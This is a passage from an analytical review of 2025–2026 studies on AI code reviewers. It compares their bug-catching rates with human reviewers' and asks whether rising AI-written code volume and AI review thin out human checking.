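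These figures measure how often the tools agree with human reviewers more than how often they find bugs. About four fifths of the tests check how the code is written rather than what it does. In one example, Claude Code flagged a database field's 200-character limit but failed the test because it did not suggest the field type the human reviewer wanted. On the 42 tests that ran the code, three of the four tools each passed 38.1%. The tests were based on human reviewers' comments, so people automatically score 100%, and the results don't show that a typical colleague would find everything the tools missed.

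*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs discovered later to the pull requests that introduced them, so every defect had already got past whatever checks the project used. On 174 such pull requests, the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, caught 8.1%, even though the model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A human reviewer who reads those comments could reasonably come to trust the tool, because useful comments don't show which defects it missed.

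The best systems in that benchmark used GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which are no longer the strongest models available. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had pointed out and the author had fixed before merging. The other half contained a bug that people found only after the merge. The researchers gave each AI agent a copy of the repository without its later history and did not tell it about the bug. They counted a bug as caught if it was among the agent's top five findings.

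The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% on the same test, and the two models came out about five months apart. Any estimate of how many bugs an AI reviewer leaves for people to find will soon be out of date.

A tool that catches most bugs may still approve a large share of faulty changes if those changes look right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang gave Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong using stricter tests and a comparison with the official fix. At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus accepted 67% at low effort and 45%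 at high effort.

| Benchmark | What the AI had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Concerns that human reviewers had raised | 20–32% per tool |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs found after merging | 8% for Gemini Code Assist; about 33% for the best systems |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | 80% for the best model |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs found after merging | 64% for the best model |
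| Shen and colleagues | Wrong changes that pass the usual tests | 22–55%, depending on model and effort |

The Django figures may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. The sample also contained far more wrong changes than a team would normally see. Shen and colleagues count about one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests as wrong. If incoming changes were wrong at that rate, roughly one in ten of those that Opus accepted at high effort would still be wrong. That is a reason for caution now that a Copilot approval can count towards a merge, although GitHub's system differs from the one tested.

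Both benchmarks of bugs found after merging may understate the work left to human reviewers, because the researchers used language models to filter out unsuitable cases. Pereira and colleagues kept only defects that a model judged possible to infer from the code, and they acknowledge that this could exclude defects a person would have caught.

### How much human checking still adds

Yang and colleagues estimate that Opus 5 and people together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. They added the bugs that Opus 5 caught to those that people had caught in the original reviews, without observing anyone working with the AI. This assumes that people would have read just as carefully with the AI's findings in front of them, and it is not known whether they would. Converting the percentages to counts shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

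| | Opus 5 caught | Opus 5 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught before merging | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People missed | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

In the original reviews, people caught 102 (36%) of the 281 bugs that Opus 5 missed. They caught 50% of bugs overall, so the AI and the human reviewers tended to miss the same bugs. The 36% also provides a baseline, which the 2024 experiment lacks, for judging whether people become less thorough after seeing Opus 5's comments. They would be checking as well as before if they still found 36% of the bugs it missed, but less thoroughly if they found only 15%.

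If human reviewers stopped checking entirely, the number of these bugs caught would fall from 821 to 719, still well above the 500 that people caught alone. The remaining 281 bugs would all reach the merged code, including 102 that human reviewers would have caught.

The researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs for the set of 500, so it doesn't accurately measure how well people review. They say the two kinds were about equally common in their data, but both the set and the data leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. If many such bugs exist, people's real catch rate is below 50%, and the AI's may also be lower than the benchmark suggests.

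Catching a bug also helps only if someone fixes it. If authors acted on 70% of Opus 5's correct findings, its 719 catches would lead to about 503 fixes, and a team whose human reviewers had stopped checking would do no better than human reviewers alone. Authors may well dismiss some correct findings. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many findings other than the 719 catches were false alarms.

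AI reviewers may miss more bugs in company code, leaving more for people to find. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, where the agents performed up to 25.5% worse. If that drop applied in full to Opus 5, it would catch about 46% of the bugs (if the figure means percentage points) or 54% (if it means a relative fall). People who catch half of the bugs alone would then need to catch at most 7% of the bugs the AI misses for the team to match that result. The team would do worse only if people stopped checking almost entirely, but careful reading would add much more than it does in the open-source projects.

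The drop is partly because only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running a test. The difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest could be because the models were trained on the public projects, and perhaps on the later fixes.

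In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught every planted textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step too early. For bugs that broke a convention of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. The experiments used only five short functions each, so these percentages mean little. One bug that required outside knowledge to catch was in a function that used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known ones. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a concern about whether the data were sorted but declared the implementation correct. A colleague who trusted that verdict would have had no reason to question the method.

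## Whether the cause is the AI reviewer or the volume of AI-written code

Human reviewers may also miss faults because they lack time. Teams that adopt an AI reviewer have usually begun using AI to write code as well, which adds to the same review queue. The extra code could lead to shorter reviews and fewer comments even if the AI reviewer had no influence on the human reviewers.

The remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers trust the AI too much, the team could hide its comments until they have finished their own review, as Tufano and colleagues suggest. That would not help reviewers who don't have enough time. They need fewer changes to read, more colleagues to share the work, or a rule about which changes can be merged without human review.

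### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, excluding those opened by bots.

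The company roughly met its goal. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and more than 43 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, up from almost none. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote something, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at roughly half of pull requests.

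The study uses a causal design for coding output but only describes company-wide trends for reviews. For output, it uses difference-in-differences to compare developers' monthly pull requests before and after they first used an AI coding tool, with 113 developers who never used one as part of the comparison group. The main estimate is that AI use had raised a given developer's output by about 46% by April 2026. Part of that figure is only an association between heavier use and higher output, and some stricter methods gave smaller, less certain effects. The design supports the claim that AI tools produced much of the extra code. For reviews, the researchers measured how many pull requests had an AI review, but did not estimate how those reviews affected human reviewers.

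### As many written reviews per person, spread over more changes

The fall from 39% to 21% looks like people withdrawing from review, but it is a share of a fast-growing total. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The number of pull requests with a substantive review, per reviewer, therefore changed by a factor of

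0.21 × 3.1 / (0.39 × 1.5) ≈ 1.1.

Individual reviewers commented on about as many changes as before, but a smaller share of changes got a comment. The table applies the company's figures to a hypothetical team that starts with 100 pull requests a month and 10 reviewers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests with a substantive review | 39 | 65 |
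| Pull requests with only silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Substantively reviewed, per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silently approved, per reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

The calculation works only if its starting figures describe the same period. The 3.1 is for April 2026 relative to January to April 2025. The study does not date the 39%, but adding the 50% of silent approvals gives the 89% at which human coverage started, so these three figures describe the same period. Among merged pull requests, substantive review had peaked at about 48% before the company set its goal, and starting from that figure would lower the result from 1.1 to 0.9.

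A separate count supports the same conclusion. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The researchers prefer the median because a few people who review a very large number of changes distort the average.

If people have a fixed amount of time for careful reviewing, the number of written reviews should stay steady, as it did. But each change may still have received less attention. By the same arithmetic, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many changes as before, and the typical change was longer. Unless people spent far more time reviewing, they spent less time on each line. Among the changes people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from 44% to 31%. The counts don't show how much of that drop came from lack of time and how much from the AI reviewer.

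The company fell behind because each author produced about twice as much, not because it hired authors faster than reviewers. If total pull requests grew 3.1 times and each active developer's output about doubled, the number of active developers grew about 1.5 times, the same as the number of reviewers, so the load on each reviewer also doubled. Many reviewers were also authors, and they now had twice as many changes of their own to finish.

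### Longer queues, then fewer human reviews

The order of events at the company fits overload better than misplaced trust alone. AI reviews became more common than human ones soon after June 2025, and the queue grew through the rest of the year. It should have shortened if people had simply begun to approve whatever the AI had passed. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, which only the slowest tenth of changes exceed, peaked near 66 hours, then came down in early 2026 as human coverage fell.

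People had not become faster at reviewing in depth. For changes with a substantive human review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because more changes went without such a review. But the monthly figures are noisy, and trust in a new tool can take months to build, so the timing does not rule out that the AI reviewer contributed.

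The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, accounting for size. After the company set its goal, people were about equally likely to review both kinds, and they left about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled ones. The AI-labelled changes might also have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure. The fall in coverage therefore seems to have affected both kinds, as would be expected if the cause were a full queue, an AI reviewer that runs on nearly everything, or a company policy.

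After reviewers started using AI coding tools themselves, their silent approvals rose faster than their substantive reviews. This could mean that people who write code with AI read their colleagues' code less closely. But their silent approvals might have risen anyway, because most developers adopted these tools while the company's queue was growing, and the analysis accounts for the company's goal only as a single before-and-after step.

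The higher volume of code and the AI reviewer may both have been necessary. Without an AI reviewer, the company might have responded to three times as many changes by tolerating a longer queue or slowing its authors down, and without the extra changes, it would have had little reason to bypass colleagues. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since the maintainers studied by Xu and colleagues handled more pull requests after adopting Copilot's reviewer, and the survey by Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI help had made reviewing easier.

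A team could separate the effect of AI reviews from that of load by randomly choosing which changes in a single queue get an AI review. Human reviewers would then face the same load with and without AI reviews. Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones within each group of changes would give some idea of the effect of load.

### When the AI approves the change

Late in the study period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers say a growing share of changes took this route but do not give a figure.

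When a company decides that certain changes don't need human review, the missing reviews are not lapses by reviewers, so they aren't cases of social loafing or automation bias. Some of the 21-point fall in human coverage was probably due to company policy, and the rest may have come from people choosing on their own to leave changes to the AI. The published figures do not separate the two.

Automatic approval has since become easier to adopt. In September 2026, five months after the company's data end, GitHub added a setting that lets an approval from Copilot count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a similar move at AI laboratories. It cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on a process in which automatic reviews serve as guardrails and people step in only for exceptions, so low human coverage is intended.

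At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were merged stayed about flat, as did the revert rate (the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one). The researchers take this as evidence against an acute collapse in quality, but not as "a clean bill of health". With three times as many pull requests, a flat revert rate still means about three times as many reverts.

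The revert rate also misses most of what a careful reviewer might catch. A team reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Coding agents make repairs easier, so developers may now repair changes that they would once have reverted. A confusing design may never lead to a revert, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. For changes merged in April 2026, there was almost no time for faults to appear before the data ended.

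Later fixes might therefore reveal more than reverts. The researchers sorted pull requests by title and branch name, and estimated that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. More defects may have been getting through, or developers may have been clearing old bugs that nobody had found time to fix. Part of the increase may not be real, because AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

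The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, developers with an AI-labelled change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than developers with a comparable change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were mainly busier. The difference between the two effects was 0.3 points after rounding and was not statistically significant (p = 0.78). This is mildly reassuring about AI-written code, but it does not show what the company lost by skipping human review, because the study compared AI-written changes with other changes, not changes that had human review with changes that did not.

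### More comments and revisions at 718 firms

A single company with an unusual goal may not represent others. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, collected by Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering work. Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the researchers could estimate the effects of adoption using difference-in-differences. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that an update from 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026.

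Both coding assistants and more independent coding agents made developers more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

This is the best evidence that AI-written code creates work for reviewers, because it draws on many firms and makes a comparison over time. However, the study measures the adoption of tools that write code, not AI reviewers, and firms that introduced agents may have switched on AI reviewers around the same time. Chen and Stratton's summary of their results does not separate human comments from those of AI tools, so AI reviewers could have written some of the additional comments, as Copilot may have done in the study by Xu and colleagues.

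If people wrote most of the comments, agent-written code made reviewers comment more. That is compatible with the thinner review at the company above, because people can put more work into the changes they discuss while leaving a larger share undiscussed. Suppose a team used to leave two comments on each of 40 changes out of 100, and now leaves three on each of 60 out of 300. Comments per discussed change have risen by half, but the average over all changes has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

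The bottleneck extends beyond review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in coding turn into smaller gains in released software, and attributes the loss to human work later in production. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.25. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, firms would therefore use only about 2.5% more AI per unit of human effort. The study is about coding tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI reviewers either. Its estimate suggests that people remained hard to replace somewhere between writing code and releasing it, so more code could put them under pressure.

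### Who comments on agent-written changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They measured the presence of AI reviewers by counting comments from AI tools and from people separately.

In these repositories, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.77% had comments only from AI tools, 10.14% only from people, and 31.09% from both. The paper's text gives the last figure as 40.34%, but the 31.09% in its table is correct, because it matches the count of 4,034 pull requests and brings the total to 100%. The 40.34% is probably that count miswritten as a percentage.

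A comparison within the same repositories does not support reading the 16% as evidence that people neglect agent-written code. The counts below are for repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the data.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
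| Comments from AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Comments from people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any human comment** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

People took part about equally often regardless of who had written the code, so the low figure in the larger sample must come partly from which repositories it includes. Duma and colleagues also count silent approvals as no review, so someone may still have read a change with "no recorded review". At the company that doubled its output, about half of all pull requests had only a silent approval.

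The content of human comments depended on whether an agent or a person had written the code. In these repositories, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Excluding those instructions and other messages to automated systems, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written change and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include short remarks such as "lgtm" and "thanks". Human participation can therefore be equal even when people discuss the code itself less on agent-written changes.

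The same counts allow a rough check on whether people are less likely to comment when an AI reviewer has commented. People commented on 29% of human-written changes with AI comments and 32% of those without, a small difference. For agent-written changes, the figures were 37% and 17%. Neither result suggests that AI comments commonly replace human participation.

This check cannot settle the question. Trivial changes may get no comments from either humans or AI, which would make human and AI comments appear together even if AI reviews discouraged people from commenting. Some AI comments on agent-written changes may be the agent's replies to someone's instructions, which would exaggerate the second difference. Duma and colleagues also did not account for the size of the changes or how many each reviewer had waiting, so although their data include AI reviewers, they cannot show whether human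 reviewers were overloaded.

### Open-source AI projects that kept reviewing

The share of pull requests that humans review does not always fall when volume rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes figures for 332 open-source AI repositories that were active in every quarter studied. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of pull requests merged per quarter grew by about half. In the combined monthly figures, people other than the pull request's author reviewed about 76% of merged pull requests at the start and 78% at the end. These rates are much higher than those Duma and colleagues found, partly because the rates here include silent approvals.

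In the full set of repositories, people reviewed 71% of AI-written changes in June 2026 and 79% of changes with no detectable sign of AI. Averaging over repositories, with more weight for those with more contributors, removed the gap. The gap therefore seems to come from which projects receive AI-written changes, not from a general reluctance to review them.

People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from accounts that submit them in bulk. The researchers identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In the repositories active throughout, they still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so much of the fall came from projects that joined the data later. The researchers did not check whether these accounts used AI. Reviewers may have been unable to keep up, or they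 may have thought the changes were too routine to need reading.

Human comments per thousand changed lines halved mostly because changes got longer. Among changes with no sign of AI, the published figures imply that human comments per reviewed change fell 24%, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.10 in June 2026. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from roughly 370 lines to 600. AI-written changes drew almost the same number of human comments, about 1.11 each.

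AI reviewers could be part of the reason for the 24% fall. The researchers excluded reviews by known AI reviewer accounts from the human counts, but their published trends do not compare changes that an AI reviewed with those it did not. Human reviewers may also have had less to criticise, since "no sign of AI" includes code that developers wrote with AI tools that leave no trace.

These projects differ from the company in ways that could explain why their coverage held. Their volume grew by half instead of tripling, and they had no shared target for merged pull requests. Their reviewers are also volunteers and employees of many organisations, who work under different rules from colleagues at one firm. The contrast is consistent with reviewers keeping up with moderate growth but falling behind when the number of changes grows much faster than the number of reviewers. But it is not known which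 of these projects used an AI reviewer, so their coverage may have held despite having one or because they had none.

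## Whether human reviewers turn to other problems or stop looking

Coverage figures show that people still review many AI-reviewed changes, but not what they look for. If the relief view is right, people reviewing these changes should write more comments and ask deeper questions about design, intent and effects on the rest of the system than they do on similar changes without AI review.

The number of comments human reviewers write about design is better evidence that they have turned to other problems than the share of their comments that are about design. Suppose a reviewer writes ten comments a week, six about routine faults and four about design, and an AI reviewer then takes over most of the routine ones. The share about design would rise even if the reviewer still wrote only four design comments a week.

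| | Before AI review | Attention moves to design | Attention to design stays the same | Reviewer checks less overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine comments | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design comments | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Share about design | 40% | 88% | 80% | 67% |

The share of design comments rises in all three cases, even when the reviewer writes half as many of them as before, so a finding that human review is now "more about design" could describe any of the three.

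### What people and AI agents comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI comments, and comes from the group that studied the three eras of review in 207 projects. It covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. AI agents started 56% of the conversations and people started the rest. A language model sorted the opening comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird developed at Microsoft.

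More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. About half of the human comments also suggested improvements. But when people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Another 4–6% passed on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to an existing file to use as a model.

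People and agents therefore divide the work roughly as the relief view recommends, but the study doesn't show that AI reviewers caused this. Bacchelli and Bird had already described reviewers asking such questions in 2013. Zhong and colleagues sorted conversations by who commented first and who wrote the code. They did not compare the same reviewers with and without an AI present, or separate human comments on AI-reviewed pull requests from those on others. Their data also begin in 2022, more than a year before CodeRabbit came out, so some of the human comments probably predate AI review in those projects.

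People asked fewer questions when an agent had written the code. Attempts to understand the change fell from 31% of their comments to 17%, while suggestions with no question or criticism attached rose from 12% to 33%. Reviewers may be less interested in the intent behind the code, or they may see little point in asking a coding agent for its reasons and simply tell it what to do, as Duma and colleagues also found. The conversations were 11.8% longer on average, but some of the extra length had little to do with the code. In one, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

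Following the same reviewers over time would better test whether they stop looking. Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, did this for agent-written code and found that reviewers gradually approved more and commented less. Agarwal and colleagues found what they consider the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both results could be right, since more changes can get a human review while each reviewer writes less. But both concern agent-written code, and neither isolates the effect of an AI reviewer.

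### Whether AI questions discourage human discussion

If an AI reviewer asks questions, human reviewers might stop asking their own. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh raise this worry in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators* (2025), which compares human and AI questions about past changes to Gerrit, an open-source code review tool. Questions made up 40% of the human comments, compared with 48% and 65% of the comments from two general language models, LLaMA2 and DBRX. The median for three older models built specifically for code review was 16%.

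In a sample of questions, 63% of those from people made a suggestion, such as whether a single line of code could do the sorting, while 73% of those from GPT-4 requested information. A pull request's author has to answer such a request, and the answer may be of no use if the tool doesn't follow up. The researchers fear that AI questions could therefore stifle conversation and discourage people from commenting in depth.

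Kazemi and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers turn to other problems or stop looking. The models generated comments on changes that people had already reviewed, so no reviewer saw the AI's questions before deciding what to write. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge relying on simulated data and call for research on real discussions.

The AI reviewers that projects use also ask far fewer questions than those models did. Adding up the categories that Zhong and colleagues published shows that about 4% of agents' comments on human-written code contained a question, compared with 43% of people's. In 88% of their comments, the agents named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything. If today's tools discourage discussion, it is more likely because their comments look finished than because they ask too much.

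Between 85% and 87% of the conversations an agent started ended after its first comment, compared with about half of those in which a person reviewed another person's code. But people didn't necessarily say less elsewhere on the pull request. In the data from Duma and colleagues, people commented on human-written changes almost as often when an AI had commented as when it had not.

Sometimes an AI comment starts a human discussion. Lin and colleagues found that 7.3% of replies to CodeRabbit's comments brought in a colleague, often because the developer thought the tool might be right but wasn't sure. Most comments received no reply, so this was only 0.7% of all the CodeRabbit comments they collected. The real figure is probably higher, because the count leaves out discussions in which nobody tagged a colleague by name.

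### What reviewers say has changed

Developers expected to spend more of their reviews on design before many reported doing so. One respondent in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* predicted a focus on architecture instead of code style. A year later, in July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues collected 2,590 survey responses at the company where they had interviewed 24 developers. They asked people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding how their reviews had changed since. About 240 to 320 people answered each of the questions below.

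| Reported change since AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on matters such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing drains me more than before | 56% | 24% |
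| Reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |

For the fourth row, the columns show the shares who said this happened more often and less often. The paper's text gives 56% and 15% for the third row, but these are probably the second row's figures, repeated by mistake.

The 71% is good evidence that reviewers believe their work has changed, but weak evidence that AI review freed them to do something better, because the survey asked what had changed since AI began helping to write code, not since it began reviewing it. Several interviewees credited AI review with clearing away small faults. Others described being forced to choose. One said so many pull requests were arriving that he reviewed more of them only at the top level and had to pick what to focus on.

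Design questions may also have moved into the pull request. Interviewees said that authors can now build a prototype so quickly that they skip discussing the design first. The team then settles design questions in review, so the reviewer writes more about design, but the team as a whole may discuss it no more than before.

The fourth row fits the reduced-checking view as closely as the first row fits the relief view. A person can easily agree with both if they think harder about whether a change is needed but read fewer of its lines. The paper reports each answer separately, so it doesn't show how many people agreed with both.

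Newman and colleagues also asked people what they do with AI comments on the pull requests they review. 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, 57% use them to understand the change or guide their attention, 47% follow up with the author, and only 4% mostly ignore them. Guidance helps if it leads a reviewer to the riskiest part of a large change, but does harm if the reviewer stops there. This may explain why, in the laboratory, developers who started from ChatGPT's review covered fewer lines between them.

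### Faster reviews without an easier load

Some 78% of respondents said AI had raised the quality of their reviewing and 4% that it had lowered it, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. Yet respondents who had used AI to review, or had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, did not find it easier to keep up with the pull requests waiting for them than those who had not. Doing either more often was not linked to less difficulty either.

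These answers are compatible if reviewers use the time they save to start on the next pull request. A reviewer who finishes in 20 minutes instead of 30 can study the design for another ten minutes or move on, and is more likely to move on when the queue is long. In that case, AI review does free up attention, but reviewers use it to cover more changes rather than to examine each one more deeply.

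The comparison is also weak because so few people at the company had avoided AI review. By the time of the survey, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request and 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. Those who had not may do unusual work or have few reviews. The interviews suggest that people with the longest queues may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide any relief it gave them.

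Respondents could pick two practices, other than AI review, that had helped most. They chose ones that give the author more work before a colleague reviews the pull request.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down what it knows about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
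| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |

These shares partly reflect how many people had encountered each practice. In a separate question about AI review, running a review before a colleague sees the change also ranked highest. This supports the idea that AI review relieves human reviewers when the author deals with the AI's comments first. It also suggests that reviewers want the author's reasons at least as much as they want fewer faults to find.

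*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found a similar preference among about 200 people asked about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Nearly 60% described asking for things such as a human's rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before they review. Only 9% described using AI for a first review or to sort incoming changes, and some of them did so to let people concentrate on design, architecture and risk.

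All of this evidence is self-reported. Newman and colleagues point out that a strategy people call helpful may not improve reviews, and only 9% of the developers they invited responded. Reviewers can report feeling rushed or thinking more about design, but they can't report defects they never noticed, so their confidence in their reviews is weak evidence of what they miss.

### How often people act on AI comments

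Records of what developers do with AI comments avoid the problems of self-report. In the open-source projects studied, developers do not carry out most of the AI reviewers' suggestions, so they are not simply deferring to them. Zhong and colleagues found that, when comments included replacement code, developers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of those made by people.

But the agents made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people. At their respective adoption rates, roughly 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones were adopted. Someone had to dismiss, ignore or deal differently with the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

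Adoption also understates how often people accepted that the AI had found a problem. The researchers examined 383 suggestions that developers replied to but did not adopt. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2% someone said they had fixed it, although the researchers found no matching change.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, used a broader measure, counting a comment as addressed if a later edit dealt with at least one of its specific points. They compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 human comments from the same 51 repositories over the same periods. Developers addressed 60% of the human comments. For the AI tools, the share ranged from 0.9% to 19.2% and was about 6% for all four combined.

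Much of that gap reflects the quality of the tools, which mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models. The most widely used tool reviewed each file as a whole and put its comments at the end, and 40% of those comments contained no specific suggestion. Sun and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to act on a comment if someone had triggered the review manually. People may pay more attention to a review they asked for, or they may ask for one when they already suspect a problem.

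CodeRabbit's much higher acceptance rate of 36.4% covers only comments that received a reply, which were 31,073 (9%) of the 332,693 that Lin and colleagues collected. A developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues found that AI comments on human-written code led to a related change about 28% of the time when nobody replied, but only 19% of the time directly after a person's reply.

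The model that classified the replies also had to count each one as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or tagged a colleague, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would count as rejecting it. For both reasons, the 56.3% rejection rate may be too high for CodeRabbit's comments as a whole, although many of the comments without a reply may have gone unread.

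Developers used their own judgement when they rejected comments. In 58% of rejections the comment was invalid, usually because the problem didn't exist. In the other 42% the suggestion was technically sound, but the developer had a reason not to follow it. One developer had left out error handling on purpose because the code was a prototype. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, while the share of rejections caused by invalid comments fell. Developers seem to have accepted more comments because the comments improved, not because developers became less critical.

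### Pull requests with comments only from AI

Developers also don't merge every pull request that only automated reviewers have commented on. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Developers merged 45% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Where both had commented, they merged between 61% and 68%.

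Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the low merge rate partly to noise. In 60% of the 98 AI-only pull requests that developers closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments raised an important issue. But they identified those issues largely by keywords, and they did not calculate the same measure for the AI-only pull requests that developers merged, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. The tools in the closed group also included GitHub's security scanner, which commented on 36 of the 98 and does a narrower job than a general AI reviewer.

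A simpler explanation is that people ignored pull requests they didn't want. A maintainer with no interest in a change has no reason to comment on it or merge it, so the merge rate would be low even if the AI reviewer's comments were excellent.

The 127 AI-only pull requests that developers merged are more relevant to whether people check less. The researchers classified pull requests by who had written review comments, so a colleague may have read some of these closely and approved them without commenting. Others may have been examined only by the tool. In the 207-project study, people often left a single short reply after an agent's summary, and those replies also don't show how closely they had read the change.

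### What rejecting AI comments says about reliance

Automation bias includes both accepting a tool's mistakes and overlooking problems the tool misses. Acceptance rates are evidence only about whether developers accept wrong comments. Developers who reject many AI comments are not simply deferring to the tool, but they may still overlook problems it didn't flag.

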